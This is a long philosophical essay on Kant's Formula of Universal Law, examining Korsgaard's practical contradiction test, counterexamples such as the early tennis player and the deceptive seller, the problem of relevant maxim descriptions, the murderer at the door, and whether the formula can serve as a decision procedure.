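The other examples are harder to deal with. Someone who buys only second-hand books to save money needs other people to buy new ones. Nearly every reader likes to save money, and if they all did it this way, the supply of second-hand books would run out. Surprise parties would surprise no one if people held them for every birthday. A bank lends out much of what its customers deposit, so it could not repay them all on the same day.

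McCarty thinks these failures are only apparent. He sorts them into three groups and gives a method for each of stating or testing the maxim properly. He argues that his rewordings, such as adding a condition, do not allow wrong maxims to pass in other cases.

Parfit also gives examples in which the person seeks no advantage. If everyone followed the maxim "Never take the first slice", nobody would eat the cake. If every driver on a narrow road waited for the oncoming car to pass, two drivers who met would never move. A woman might decide to have no children so that she has more energy to work for the future of humanity. If everyone did so, humanity would have no future to work for, but she does nothing wrong.

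His example of duelling is odder still, because the test rejects the maxim of a man who spares his opponents but permits that of a man who shoots to kill. The first man's maxim is to fight duels to preserve his honour but always to shoot to miss. If everyone did this, duelling would become a farce and die out, so it would no longer preserve anyone's honour. The second man's maxim is to fight duels for the same reason but always to shoot to kill, which would leave the practice intact if everyone adopted it.

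### Becoming a doctor

Korsgaard knew of one objection like these and answered it in a note. The objection concerns someone who becomes a doctor to earn a living. If everyone who had to earn a living became a doctor, there would be far more doctors than patients could pay for, and few of them would earn a living.

She answers that the reasoning behind this maxim is constitutive rather than purely instrumental. A false promise is only a means of getting money, whereas being a doctor is an instance of what the person wants, a profession with certain features. She says that the more of those features we specify, the closer we come to the reasons that the maxim should contain and that we can test.

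Suppose a student wants secure work that uses her gift for biology and brings her into contact with people. Her maxim is then to enter a profession with those features. If everyone who wanted them did the same, some would become doctors and others physiotherapists or biology teachers, while people with different tastes would farm or build houses. She could still get what she wants. Framing the maxim this way reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because it relies on people's tastes being varied enough. If everyone happened to want exactly what she wants, her maxim would fail, though her choice of career would be no worse.

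The reply does not help the tennis player. He goes early as a means to getting a court, because few other people are there then. Parfit's Romantic poets wanted to experience being the only human being in some wilderness, and describing their aim more fully only makes it clearer that they could not all achieve it in the same place. The reader of second-hand books wants them cheap, and there is nothing more to specify. These are instrumental maxims, the kind for which Korsgaard says the test works most smoothly.

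### Depending on people and exploiting them

Two people want to be first in a queue for theatre tickets. One arrives at dawn, and the other pushes in. If everyone who wanted to be first arrived at dawn, arriving then would no longer secure first place, and if everyone pushed in, there would be no queue. Both maxims fail the test, but only the person who pushes in does anything wrong.

The tennis player who gets up early depends on his neighbours preferring to sleep. They are not staying in bed for anyone's sake, no rule keeps them at home, and he would have no complaint against them if they all turned up at dawn tomorrow. The queue-jumper, by contrast, depends on other people obeying a rule that applies to him as much as to them, as do the borrower and the candidate who cheats in an examination.

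The test does not detect this difference, because its third step depends only on whether the purpose would be thwarted, not on why other people currently act otherwise. A defender could add a question about whether the agent exploits other people's compliance with a rule that applies to him. But if "applies to him" means that he ought to obey the rule, the defender is assuming what the test was supposed to establish. If it means only that other people believe in the rule and keep it, then some people who exploit their compliance are right to do so.

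Parfit gives several cases of this. A German civilian during the Second World War lies to the police to help Jews escape. The police believe him because most people think it is wrong to lie to the police. If everyone were known to think such lies permissible, the police would stop believing civilians, and the lie would save nobody. A soldier helps Jews escape by disobeying orders, which he can do only because his officers expect obedience. Both men exploit other people's conscientiousness as directly as the borrower does. The case of the enslaved person with the forged pass has the same structure.

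Parfit further concludes from these examples that even when the test condemns a wrong act, it does so for the wrong reason. The false promise and the lie to the police differ only in what the liar hopes to achieve, and the test does not take that difference into account. The practical reading does include the purpose in the maxim, but uses it only to check whether the plan would work, so it cannot treat saving a life differently from getting a loan.

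Banham objects in *Parfit and Kant on Universal Law (II)* (2012) that Parfit brings in practices he already thinks bad without asking why Kant concentrated on the cases he did. This is a fair point about how to read Kant, but if self-defeat is supposed to be what makes an action wrong, it should also do so in cases Kant didn't choose.

### Party members and crooked sellers

In his 2005 critique, Kaplan argues that the practical test cannot handle a full range of maxims, has no distinct advantage over the other readings, and is internally incoherent. Korsgaard had already conceded that suicide and some killings are difficult for her reading. Two of Kaplan's cases are in one respect more troubling, because they concern careers and commerce, where her reading should work best.

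One case concerns a Nazi party member who seeks advancement. A defender of the test might say that if every ambitious member did what he does, the competition would undermine his chances. Kaplan answers that the competition would only be stiffer. To advance, the man has to be better at his activities than his rivals, but the activities themselves need not be exceptional.

This seems right. If stiffer competition were enough to thwart the party member's purpose, it would also thwart the purpose of a nurse who hopes to win promotion by working hard. The party member's career is objectionable because of what the party does to other people, however many members share his ambition.

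The other case is a seller who deceives inexperienced customers. If all sellers did this to increase their profits, their customers would eventually learn. But new customers keep arriving, as people grow up or buy their first car. Kaplan suggests that this may be why the maxim passes.

Korsgaard could reply that in the universalised world everyone knows what sellers do, just as lenders know what borrowers do. That knowledge protects lenders, who can refuse the loan, but it protects newcomers less. A tourist may know that taxi drivers overcharge tourists and still not know the proper fare or have any other way to reach her hotel.

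Millgram (2003), in *Does the Categorical Imperative Give Rise to a Contradiction in the Will?*, gives a real example of a general practice of deception that has survived. Airlines, he says, publish schedules they know they cannot keep, because this lets them use their capital more efficiently, yet passengers still believe the schedules and plan around them. A Kantian can accept this as a fact about people and adjust the moral conclusions to fit, or can base the verdict on how rational people should respond, which is to stop believing once a practice of lying is obvious. Millgram thinks the second approach is more in Kant's spirit. It would condemn the airlines, but not obviously the seller, whose customers may be suspicious enough and simply not know what a fair price is.

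### The charge of incoherence

Kaplan directs his charge of internal incoherence at the first stage of the test, where the success of an action such as asking for a loan depends on circumstances that could easily have been different. The second stage worries him less. Being born into a particular social class may affect how much a person can achieve in general, but he counts this as luck and says that the means of becoming more effective stay the same.

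Korsgaard derives first-stage contradictions from the analytic link between willing an end and willing the means, which holds for every rational being. This creates a difficulty for her, because whether a maxim produces a contradiction can depend on accidental facts, such as how many inexperienced customers come to market.

"Incoherent" may be too strong a word for this. Even if it is analytic that a rational person wills the means to his ends, which means will work can still be a question of fact. In Kant's own example of bisecting a line, a person has to learn from geometry that drawing two arcs will do it. The problem is instead that the duty becomes less strict. A perfect duty not to cheat newcomers should not lapse while a town is growing and return when people stop moving there.

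Kaplan suggests that if his critique succeeds, Wood's argument for relying only on the impossibility of the promise may be useful after all.

Galvin reaches a similar conclusion in *Maxims and Practical Contradictions* (2011). He argues that if the maxim of an action that violates a perfect duty is contradictory on the practical reading, it is also contradictory on the logical reading. He also denies that the practical reading settles which description of an action belongs in the maxim, and considers the other arguments for it inconclusive at best. Since he thinks the logical reading fits Kant's text better, he advises sympathetic interpreters to work on that one.

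Korsgaard would dispute Galvin's first claim, because she thinks her reading condemns murdering a rival for a job and the logical reading does not. But if Galvin is right, the practical reading does worse than the logical one. As Kahn pointed out, it condemns everything the logical reading condemns. It also condemns people who stand up at lectures and the man who goes to the tennis courts at seven. The logical reading permits both; everyone can go to the courts at seven, for example, even if few get to play. On Galvin's view, none of these additional people violates a perfect duty.

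That would not make the logical reading adequate. Party members could all go on seeking advancement, and sellers could all go on deceiving newcomers, so their maxims pass the logical test as well.

### Too strong or too weak

Parfit argues that any test based on whether a maxim could still succeed if everyone adopted it faces a dilemma. If the test requires that everyone be able to succeed, it condemns becoming a doctor, as well as trying to win an Olympic gold medal or discover the causes of cancer. If it requires only that someone be able to succeed, it condemns hardly anything.

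He illustrates the second problem with the maxim of lying whenever it would benefit the liar. People seldom gain by deceiving others, he says, and in most cases where they would gain, a lie would be unlikely to deceive. They often gain by telling the truth. So even in a world of self-interested liars, most statements would be true, most people would know this, and some lies would still work. Similarly, if everyone stole whenever it benefited them, people would still have property, they would not always manage to protect it, and some thieves would get what they wanted.

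Parfit thinks most maxims that matter fall between these extremes. Even in the best circumstances, not everyone could succeed in acting on them, and even in the worst, some people would. He considers a compromise, on which a maxim fails if its universal adoption would greatly reduce the number of people who succeed in acting on it. This would condemn more lies, but also surprise parties. According to *Parfit and Kant on Universal Laws (III)*, he concluded in the 2008 draft that, of such tests, "none contains a good idea".

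Korsgaard's test asks whether the action would still achieve *my* purpose, not whether it would work for everyone or for no one, so it does not fall neatly on either side of the dilemma. It gives a clear answer for a specific maxim such as the borrower's. But under the maxim of lying whenever it pays, my lies would sometimes work, and she would have to say how often they must work for the maxim to pass.

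Banham replies in *Parfit and Kant on Universal Law (II)* that Kant's example concerns lying promises, not lying in general, and that universal lying would undermine promises just as Kant says. The example survives, and Parfit accepts that Kant's prediction about promises may be true. But Parfit also cites a passage from Kant's lectures about someone whose maxim is to tell an untruth whenever it would bring him great advantage, so Kant evidently thought he could assess the general maxim too.

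### Parfit's revision and a Kantian answer

Parfit asks what people could rationally will instead of whether a maxim would succeed. He also rejects testing maxims, if a maxim is a policy. He imagines an egoist whose only policy is to do whatever would be best for himself. This man cannot rationally will that everyone be an egoist, because he would suffer from it, so Kant's formula seems to condemn everything he does, even saving a drowning child in the hope of a reward. Parfit (2017) concludes that whether an act is contrary to duty cannot depend on the policy behind it.

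Hoesch and Sticker (2021), in *Parfit's Mixed Maxim Objection against the Formula of Universal Law Reconsidered*, quote the formula Parfit finally adopted. Under this formula, an act is wrong unless acts of that kind are permitted by some principle that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept.

This formula handles the earlier cases fairly well. Everyone could rationally will a principle that lets people use public courts whenever they are free, and inexperienced customers have strong reasons to reject one that lets sellers deceive them. But "rationally" means much more here than it did for Korsgaard. Parfit thinks that people who know the facts are rational to the extent that they respond to reasons, and that these reasons come from what is worth achieving, including other people's well-being. To avoid circularity, he excludes people's beliefs about which acts are wrong. Applying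 the formula still requires judging how strong each person's reasons are, whereas Korsgaard's test required the borrower to accept only that he wanted the money.

Hoesch and Sticker defend the view that maxims are policies. They say the formula judges maxims and does not imply that every act on a bad maxim is a bad act. They also think the egoist's policy is a fault even when it does no harm. If he takes medicine for a cold, he is ready to take it even if a dying person needs it, and this readiness is a fault in him whether or not such a person exists.

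They accept that ethics also has to say which acts are permissible, and they propose a version of the view that an act is permissible if a person could perform it on some permissible maxim. On this view, the egoist may pay his debt, since an honest person could pay it on a maxim of honesty.

This would also clear the tennis player's act. He could play at seven on Sunday because he feels freshest then, and people who play when they feel freshest will not all choose the same hour. But his actual maxim still fails, and Hoesch and Sticker's account of what is wrong with the egoist doesn't apply to him, because he isn't ready to harm anyone for an empty court.

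Combining Hoesch and Sticker's proposal with the practical test would also make the test's other errors worse. If an act is permissible whenever it fits some maxim that passes, every wrong maxim that passes makes more acts permissible. The saboteur who makes false promises to destroy people's trust in credit has a maxim that passes, so the borrower could defend his own false promise by saying that a saboteur might have made it. Hoesch and Sticker themselves face less of this problem because they work with Parfit's question about what people could rationally will.

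### Whether the errors have one cause

Forschler, in *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, traces these failures to a substitution in Kant's argument. Kant first wants a principle on which, if an action is justified for one person, it is justified for anyone in the same conditions, a requirement philosophers now call moral supervenience. But on Forschler's account, the Formula of Universal Law tests whether a person could rationally will to adopt a maxim if this would cause everyone to adopt it.

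The two questions can have different answers when universal adoption changes the conditions. The tennis player can agree that anyone who finds the courts empty may play. But if everyone adopted his maxim, the courts would be full, and imagining full courts does not test what he thinks about empty ones. The same explanation works for second-hand books and the savings account.

It does not explain why wrong maxims pass. The seller can agree that anyone in his position may deceive newcomers, and the party member can say the same about seeking advancement. Returning to supervenience would not rule out either maxim. It might even permit the borrower's, since he can say that anyone may make a false promise where most people keep theirs.

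The errors still have a common source, in a sense. The practical test checks whether a plan works only because other people don't follow it. Free riding depends on others in this way, which is why the test handles the false promise so well. But the test also rejects the tennis player's plan, which has this dependence and wrongs nobody, and passes the seller's plan, which wrongs his customers without it.

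However, no single repair would correct both errors. The test would clear the tennis player only if it took account of why his neighbours stay at home, and it would condemn the seller only if it counted the customer's loss, even though that loss does not spoil the seller's plan.

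## Describing the maxim, and the case for judgement over procedure

All of these cases began with a maxim that someone had already stated. But the same act fits many maxims, and the choice among them can change the verdict.

Suppose Daniel is short of money. On 3 March he gets £200 from his cousin Ruth by promising to pay it back on Friday, knowing that he will not. He also thinks Ruth lends to relatives too readily, and tells himself that losing some money will do her good. Each maxim in the table fits what he does.

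| Description | Maxim | If everyone acted on it | Practical test |
|---|---|---|---|
| With names and dates | On 3 March, Daniel will make his cousin Ruth a false promise of repayment, to get £200 | One man tells one lie, and people go on trusting promises | Passes |
| At the usual level | When I am short of money, I will make a false promise of repayment, to get a loan | Lenders stop believing such promises | Fails |
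| Very broadly | When I need something, I will ask my family, to get it | Families still help | Passes |
| With a different purpose | When a relative lends too readily, I will borrow from her on a false promise, to cure her of it | Relatives stop lending, as Daniel wanted | Passes |

Only the usual wording condemns him.

If everyone in the universalised world knows the law, wording the maxim with names and dates doesn't help Daniel, because Ruth knows that he will lie to her on 3 March and keeps her money. He does better with a detail she cannot see. Suppose he has exactly seventeen coins in his pocket, and his maxim is to make false promises for cash whenever he has that number. Ruth may know that people with seventeen coins lie to their relatives, but she can't count his coins, and so few people carry that number that she risks little by believing him. A maxim can therefore be tailored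 to pass the test without using names.

The broad wording passes because it leaves out the lie, but broad wordings don't always favour the agent. "I will say whatever gets me what I want" also fits what Daniel does, and the test doesn't clearly pass or fail it. The same is true of Parfit's maxim of lying whenever it benefits the liar.

### Anscombe's complaint

In *Modern Moral Philosophy*, Elizabeth Anscombe (1958) called Kant's rule about universalisable maxims "useless without stipulations as to what shall count as a relevant description". She thought Kant felt so strongly about lying that it never occurred to him to describe a lie as anything other than just a lie, such as a lie in particular circumstances. She made the same complaint about Mill. He wanted people to follow whichever principle of utility covered their act, but nearly any act can be described so that it falls under several.

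An obvious remedy is to restrict what a maxim may contain. Timmons mentions a rule against proper names, on the ground that an act cannot be wrong just because Mark Timmons did it. As he says, such restrictions help little, since a description in general terms can still single out one person.

A ban on all unusual detail would go too far. Vaccarino Bremner (2022), in *Practical judgment as reflective judgment*, takes an example from Jonathan Dancy, who thinks that moral judgement does not depend on general principles. Causing someone pain is wrong, but not if the pain is a lawful punishment for an offence. If the court convicted the person unjustly, it is wrong after all. Each new fact reverses the verdict, and a decent judge would want to know both. So a solution to Anscombe's problem has to let in facts like these and keep out Daniel's coins.

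### The principle a person really acts on

In *Acting on Principle*, O'Neill answered that Kant had already supplied the stipulation. The maxim to test is the one on which the person acts or proposes to act, and nobody may substitute another. Daniel's coins are not part of his plan, because he would have told Ruth the same story if he had sixteen coins.

Pruss (2000), in *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, gives the example of a man who kills a noisy neighbour. The man's supposed maxim is to murder men who play the piano loudly at night in third-storey, south-facing flats, who trained as accountants, and who have a certain height and weight, specified to several decimal places. This has the grammatical form of a maxim, but Pruss doubts that any sane person could hold it, since the victim's height has no bearing on the reasons for killing him.

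This answer deals with tailoring and needs no moral premise. Whether Daniel would have lied with sixteen coins, or to a cousin who was careful with money, is a question about his psychology. If he would have lied to the careful cousin, curing Ruth of lending was not his purpose.

O'Neill's answer has a drawback, because people can be wrong about what they are doing. Suppose Daniel has persuaded himself that relatives never expect repayment and that "I'll pay you back on Friday" is a polite way of asking for a gift. His maxim is then to ask for gifts in the customary words, and it passes the test even though Ruth wanted her money back. O'Neill accepted this consequence. In a passage Timmons quotes, she says that Kant's theory tells us "how to decide rightly rather than whether actions are right".

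She also advised people to check their maxims for ignorance, bias and self-deception. Timmons objects that this advice needs the standard of relevance she had given up looking for. Explaining why Daniel's ignorance of what Ruth expects is harmful, when his ignorance of which nerves move his tongue is harmless, requires saying what matters morally. The checking therefore involves moral content before the test begins.

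In later work O'Neill treated maxims as a person's fundamental intentions, which are fairly general and guide more specific ones. Timmons replies that intentions come at many levels of generality and that O'Neill doesn't say which level to use. Wood similarly wrote in 1999 that people can describe their intentions quite accurately in more or less detail. Daniel's practice of lying for money may be part of a wider policy of getting whatever he can from his family, in which case he really acts on both.

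### What people learn to notice

Barbara Herman answers that people come to the test already trained. As they grow up, they acquire what she calls rules of moral salience, from which they learn what to notice in a situation. The rules supply the categories in which a person frames a maxim, but they do not prescribe what anyone ought to do. For example, if Daniel's parents brought him up properly, he sees that he is about to deceive Ruth and gives no thought to his coins.

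Herman says openly that moral content comes in first. In her view, moral deliberation does not start from a maxim with no moral content.

The main drawback is that the result depends on a person's upbringing. Someone raised among slave owners may have learned to see a fugitive as lost property, and the maxim of returning lost property to its owner easily passes. Herman can answer that such training is defective because it hides a person's agency. She grounds her rules in what Kant called the fact of reason, our direct awareness that the moral law binds us, which she thinks also makes us aware of what it is to be a moral agent.

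Vaccarino Bremner doubts that Kant's text allows this, because the passage on the fact of reason leads straight to the Formula of Universal Law and so gives no separate basis for deciding what goes into a maxim. O'Neill's *Modern Moral Philosophy and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* (2004) similarly objects that those passages concern the standing of practical reason, not judgement. Others, such as Tsu, deny that rules play any essential role in moral perception.

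O'Neill wanted to separate noticing from deciding. She wrote that a person who notices bullying still has to decide whether to step in. Vaccarino Bremner replies that someone who sees the scene as bullying rather than teasing has already made much of that decision. This seems right, and it applies to Daniel. Once he thinks of his words to Ruth as a lie rather than as family manners, he has little left to learn from the test.

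Vaccarino Bremner's own proposal uses Kant's distinction, in the *Critique of Judgment*, between applying a concept we already have to a case and finding a concept for a case when we have none. Kant called the second reflective judgement. She thinks people use it to form maxims and to revise them when they meet something their old categories don't fit, as a slave owner's son might when he talks to the fugitive. That would allow people to correct their training. But there is no rule for when to revise, and someone who never notices that his categories don't fit won't begin to revise his maxims.

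### Finding what is relevant in Kant's other formula

A maxim should mention all the morally relevant features of the act and its circumstances, and nothing else. Timmons takes the standard of relevance from Kant's own moral theory. He agrees with R. M. Hare that nobody can pick out the morally relevant features of a situation from a neutral position, because to call a feature relevant is already to treat it as a reason for or against a moral judgement. On his account, the Formula of Humanity contains Kant's view of what makes acts right or wrong, which concerns how they affect rational nature in oneself and others. The relevant kinds of act are those named in the duties that Kant derives from this formula in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, such as lying, servility and ingratitude.

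This rules out the seventeen coins, since they have no bearing on anybody's rational nature. It also helps with some harmless maxims that had failed. The tennis player who goes to the courts at seven on Sundays would have to leave out the hour. The maxim would then be to play on public courts when they are unoccupied, and that maxim passes.

Timmons grants that maxims written this way are morally loaded. He denies that this makes the test circular, because he never expected the Formula of Universal Law to reveal what is relevant. He points out that Kant's examples were already loaded in the same way.

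It is harder to say what the test adds. If Daniel knows that he is deceiving Ruth, and that his act would be wrong because it manipulates her, he seems to know that he shouldn't do it before he universalises anything. Timmons replies that people quibble with duties they find inconvenient, and that the universality test makes them step back from their own interests. The test also helps when some features of an act count for it and others against.

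That is a good reason to use the test as a check on one's honesty. But Timmons also claims that the test is fully reliable once the maxim includes everything relevant. On the practical reading it is not, because a seller who cheats inexperienced customers can write the deception into his maxim and will still make his profit when every other seller does the same.

Timmons also quotes an old doubt about the Formula of Humanity from Marcus Singer, who thought that nobody can tell whether an act treats someone merely as a means until he has judged by some other standard that the act is wrong. If Singer is right, Timmons has moved Anscombe's problem to a different formula without solving it. Timmons blames this dismissive attitude on interpreters who assume that the Formula of Universal Law alone determines our duties. Kant's list of duties gives the Formula of Humanity some content, but people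 still have to decide what counts as servility.

### The murderer at the door

Timmons's example of an act with features that count both for and against it is a lie told to save a life. You know that a man means to kill your friend, and he asks you whether your friend is in your house. In a 1797 essay replying to the French writer Benjamin Constant, Kant said that you must not lie even then. He added that if you did, the law might hold you responsible for what followed. For example, if you said your friend was out, and he had in fact slipped away unseen, the murderer might leave, meet him in the street and kill him.

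It is doubtful whether Kant was applying the Formula of Universal Law in his essay on the murderer at the door. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (2025) places the essay in the philosophy of law, not ethics. Kant argues in the essay that lying, or a right to lie, threatens the possibility of contracts and so wrongs humanity in general. The paper calls this argument "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a pamphlet that Michaelis published in 1750. This leaves open what the formula implies about the case.

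Korsgaard took up that question in 1986 and concluded that the lie passes.

1. A general practice of lying would defeat most lies, as it defeats the borrower's false promise.
2. A murderer who expects to get what he wants by asking questions must suppose that you don't know who he is. He is already deceiving you.
3. In the universalised world everyone lies to murderers in order to protect their victims, and murderers know it.
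4. But this murderer thinks you don't realise that you are talking to one. He therefore has no reason to expect a lie.
5. The lie still works, so the maxim passes.

Korsgaard confirms the result with a test from Kant's political writings, which treats a maxim as suspect if announcing it would defeat its purpose. You can announce that you lie to murderers and still deceive this one. In a note, she considers a murderer who tries to work out the truth by reversing your answer. She replies that you announce that you will say whatever conceals the truth, which need not always be the opposite of the truth.

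The murderer may ask his question without giving a reason. Korsgaard counts this as deception too, if he relies on your assuming something harmless, such as a family emergency. But if he says he has come to kill your friend, the argument no longer applies. He knows that you know his purpose, and he would not believe you if lying in such cases were a universal practice. She thinks your only recourse then is to refuse to answer, though she would allow a lie on other grounds if he used force to make you answer.

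Refusing to answer is poor protection. Korsgaard herself says that in the ordinary case it almost inevitably arouses suspicion. If the callers are police openly looking for Jews, they will search the house.

The verdict also depends on the wrong fact, since the test lets you lie only to the devious murderer, although your friend is in as much danger from a frank one. The same reasoning would permit a drug dealer to lie to an undercover policewoman about where he keeps his stock. Suppose he has recognised her, but she believes her disguise is working. Even if every dealer lied to the officers he recognised, she would still believe him, because she thinks he takes her for a customer.

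This is a problem for Timmons as well. He describes the maxim as lying to a would-be murderer in order to save an innocent person. This description includes the features that bear on humanity, and he says that the maxim can presumably be universalised. On the practical reading, it can be if the murderer is hiding his aim, but Timmons's maxim leaves that out.

Korsgaard also relies on the Formula of Humanity. She argues that it condemns every lie, because nobody can agree to a deception while it is deceiving them. If Ruth sees through Daniel's promise and hands over the money anyway, she is giving him a present and only pretending to accept the promise. Korsgaard therefore proposes a two-level theory. The Formula of Humanity describes how people should treat each other in ordinary life, and they may depart from it when keeping to it would make them tools of evil. The Formula of Universal Law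 sets a minimum that they must meet even then. Her theory requires the Formula of Universal Law to permit this lie, and the next objection is that it does not.

### What the murderer can work out

Pruss accepts Korsgaard's reading of the contradiction but argues that the lie fails. In the universalised world, the murderer knows that everyone lies when speaking to a murderer about his victim. He also knows that you are speaking to a murderer, since he is one, so he concludes that you will lie.

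Korsgaard's argument works only if the maxim is to lie when you *believe* that you are speaking to a murderer. Even if everyone acted on this maxim, the murderer couldn't infer that you will lie, because he thinks you believe he is harmless. So the verdict depends on whether the maxim refers to the fact that he is a murderer or to your belief that he is one.

Pruss holds that maxims normally mention facts, because people reason "he is a murderer, so I will lie" without bringing in their own beliefs. A maxim also expresses what someone values, and a person who wants to learn from the wise does not value learning from people who merely seem wise to her. He also argues that if a philanthropist wants to fund good scientists but can't recognise them, her friends help her by exposing the quacks. They would have no reason to do that if her maxim were to fund whoever she thought was good.

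His remaining example concerns a drug that cures a common, unpleasant disease but kills people who have a rarer one that doctors easily mistake for it. A doctor who knows that her patient has the common disease is right to prescribe the drug. But if every doctor who thought she knew this prescribed it to make humankind happier, the deaths would outweigh the relief. The belief version of the maxim therefore fails even though the act is right. This example proves less than Pruss needs, because if the doctor's purpose is to cure the patient in front of her, as it usually would be, other doctors' mistakes don't defeat it and the belief version passes.

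Pruss accepts an odd result of his view. If it is a law of nature that people lie to murderers, they lie even to murderers they have not recognised. He says that nature would cause them to do this without their acting on any maxim. But then they would not be lying in order to protect anyone, whereas Korsgaard's test requires a world in which lying is the standard procedure for protecting people. Her version of the maxim seems better suited to her test, even if Pruss is right about how people ordinarily reason.

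We can't use O'Neill's answer to choose between the two maxims. We can ask whether Daniel would have lied with sixteen coins, but a similar question won't help here. Nobody can act on a fact without believing it, so the person at the door would do the same things under either maxim. The verdict here changes with the description, even though nobody has tailored the description.

### The formula as a compass

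Many Kantians conclude that critics are wrong to expect the formula to provide an algorithm. Wood (2017), in *How a Kantian decides what to do*, argues that Kantian ethics offers no explicit criterion of right action. He thinks testing maxims is only a way of judging whether an act is a permissible exception to a duty that people already recognise, and that conscience is more important. On this view, Daniel can know without the formula that he should keep his promises, but he needs it when he starts to think that his case is special.

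Kant's account of judgement in the *Critique of Pure Reason* provides a more general argument. A rule doesn't determine which cases it covers, and any further rule for deciding that would also have to be applied. Kant concluded that applying rules is a talent that can be practised but not taught. Dunn (2026), in *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens*, cites Kant's example of a doctor who knows plenty of theory but can't apply it to actual cases. Dunn adds that a verdict on a maxim concerns a type of act, and a person still has to find a particular act of that type. Daniel may know that he must not lie to Ruth and still have to work out how to ask her for money honestly.

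The regress is real, but it doesn't rule out an algorithm, if that means a method that needs no moral judgement. Filling in a tax form takes some judgement, yet two clerks with opposite politics can arrive at the same sum. Dunn's point doesn't rule out an algorithm either, since a test may forbid one act and leave the choice among the others open. Herman's argument is more serious, because she holds that writing the maxim takes moral judgement. If she and Timmons are right, two people who disagree about what matters will give the test different maxims.

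According to Bagnoli (2021), in *The Practical Significance of Kant's Categorical Imperative*, an ambitious decision procedure would have to give a verdict on every action, work without help from other principles, apply to particular acts in particular circumstances, explain its verdicts and hold for the widest possible audience. Kant claimed some of this for his formula, which he thought sufficient by itself and binding on all rational beings. But he did not promise a verdict on every action, because he allowed that grounds of obligation can conflict.

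She traces the expectation of a procedure to Kant's reception in Britain, where utilitarians dominated the debate. The term comes from decision theory, where a procedure has to guide people whatever they value. She remarks that the formula would make a worse algorithm than almost any other. She thinks its practical use is to give people a standpoint from which to assess their own proposals for action and govern themselves. Respect for the moral law helps them do this by changing what they take an interest in.

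Bagnoli's account makes good sense of Kant's comparison with a compass, but it makes the formula hard to criticise. If someone uses the formula sincerely and reaches a terrible conclusion, Bagnoli can say that he judged badly. A critic will want to know how he could have discovered his error by using the formula.

In *Kant's Self-Legislation Procedure Reconsidered*, Piper (2012) argues that Kant did hope to derive particular duties from universal law, but that his own account of the moral law undermines this hope. On her view, Kantians who try to refine his formula into a workable decision procedure cannot claim his authority for it.

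### Rawls's four steps

John Rawls, who taught Herman, Korsgaard and O'Neill, gave the best-known procedural version. He called it the CI-procedure, for "categorical imperative", and set it out in his *Lectures on the History of Moral Philosophy* (2000):

1. State the maxim, with its action, circumstances and purpose.
2. Generalise it to everyone.
3. Turn it into a law of nature, on which everyone always does so.
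4. Add this law to the existing laws of nature, and work out what the world would be like once its effects had settled.

A person may act on the maxim only if he could intend to act on it as a member of that world and could also will that world. Rawls assumes at the start that the maxim is sincere, meaning that it states the person's actual reasons, and that it is rational from his point of view. This assumption excludes the seventeen coins example in the same way O'Neill did.

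Moral content enters later in the procedure. When people consider whether they can will the new world, Rawls asks them to ignore their own particular features and their place in that world, and to think about what he calls true human needs. These conditions help him condemn even a rich man who never helps anyone. But they are conditions of fairness, and Korsgaard's test was meant to work without them.

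Rawls did not intend the procedure as an alternative to the view that the formula only guides judgement, though it looks like one. In a passage Bagnoli quotes, he called it "a serious misconception" to treat the procedure as an algorithm that produces correct judgements more or less mechanically. He also denied that it was a set of debating rules for exposing liars and cheats. He thought people who use it must already share a capacity for moral judgement.

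Rawls still expected the procedure to give definite results, with enough structure to show that suitably many maxims are fit, or unfit, to be universal laws. It would fail by that standard if it passed nearly every maxim, or if its verdicts were regularly absurd. Wood's standard is more modest. The procedure succeeds if a person who is tempted to make an exception finds out whether he may. Bagnoli would add that he governs himself better after considering the question. Neither Wood nor Bagnoli requires two people to agree on every case.

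A decision procedure in the strict sense does need that, at least once the description is fixed. Korsgaard and Pruss agree about the murderer, the lie and the kind of contradiction to look for, but they reach opposite verdicts because one puts a belief into the maxim and the other puts in a fact. Someone would have to make that choice before a program could run.

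## Predicting what would happen if everyone did it

Even with the maxim's wording fixed, someone has to predict what would happen if everyone acted on it. Kant predicted the lenders' reaction in one sentence, and most readers find that prediction obvious. But it depends on assumptions about who counts as everyone, what they know, how institutions respond and how long the effects take. Kant hardly discussed these assumptions, and changing any of them can reverse a verdict.

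### Who "everyone" is

Korsgaard extends the action to everyone who shares the agent's purpose and circumstances. In the borrower's case, everyone short of money makes false promises to get it, including people who would rather go hungry than cheat a lender. They have no choice, because the maxim is a law of nature in the imagined world.

In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020), the psychologists Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues propose a different group. They suggest that when people ask "What if everyone did that?", they mean "What if everyone *felt free* to do it?" The only people who would then act are the "interested parties", those who would do it if they had no moral objection. This reading avoids a problem with the literal question, which would make it wrong to be a dentist because a society made up entirely of dentists would collapse. Nearly everyone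 already feels free to become a dentist, but few want to, so there is no collapse.

Under this interpretation, the man who plays tennis at seven on Sundays passes the test. His neighbours already feel free to play then and would rather sleep, so in the imagined world the courts are as empty as before. The reader who buys only second-hand books also passes. However, the borrower might pass too. Some people short of money would repay their loans even if they saw nothing wrong with lying, perhaps because they are fond of the lender or expect to need him again. If enough of them did, lenders might go on believing promises.

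### What people know

A lender can laugh at the borrower only if he knows about the law. According to Kleingeld, Kant states this assumption in his lectures on natural law, where he discusses the related maxim of not keeping one's promises. In a world with that law, a person knows that he doesn't keep his promises and that others know it, so nobody can make a genuine promise.

But a lender can know that people in need lie without knowing which of his customers are in need. Daniel's trick with the seventeen coins depends on this gap. A defender of the test could close it by assuming that everyone also knows everyone else's circumstances and beliefs. Daniel's trick would then fail, but so would the lie that Korsgaard permits you to tell the murderer at the door, because he would know that you had recognised him. So a defender of Korsgaard's verdicts has to assume that people know enough to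 see through the borrower's lie but not enough to see through the lie to the murderer.

### Whether institutions adapt, and for how long

Korsgaard assumes that institutions respond to what people do, and some of her verdicts depend on this assumption. If the school in her examination example had to keep its exam and admit everyone who passed, cheating would still get people in.

Whether a false promise to repay a loan fails the test depends on how lenders adapt. If they demand collateral, the promise is useless, as Korsgaard expects. But they might instead keep accepting promises and raise interest rates to cover the bad debts. The false promise would then still work, because a higher rate won't deter a borrower who never intends to pay it.

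Whether an action still serves its purpose when everyone does it can also depend on when one checks. In one story from Levine and colleagues' experiments, twenty people on holiday fish in the same lake, and a new hook that catches many more fish goes on sale. If more than seven of them use it, the fish population will collapse by the end of the summer. If all twenty start using it on the same day, they all catch more that evening, but by September nobody catches anything.

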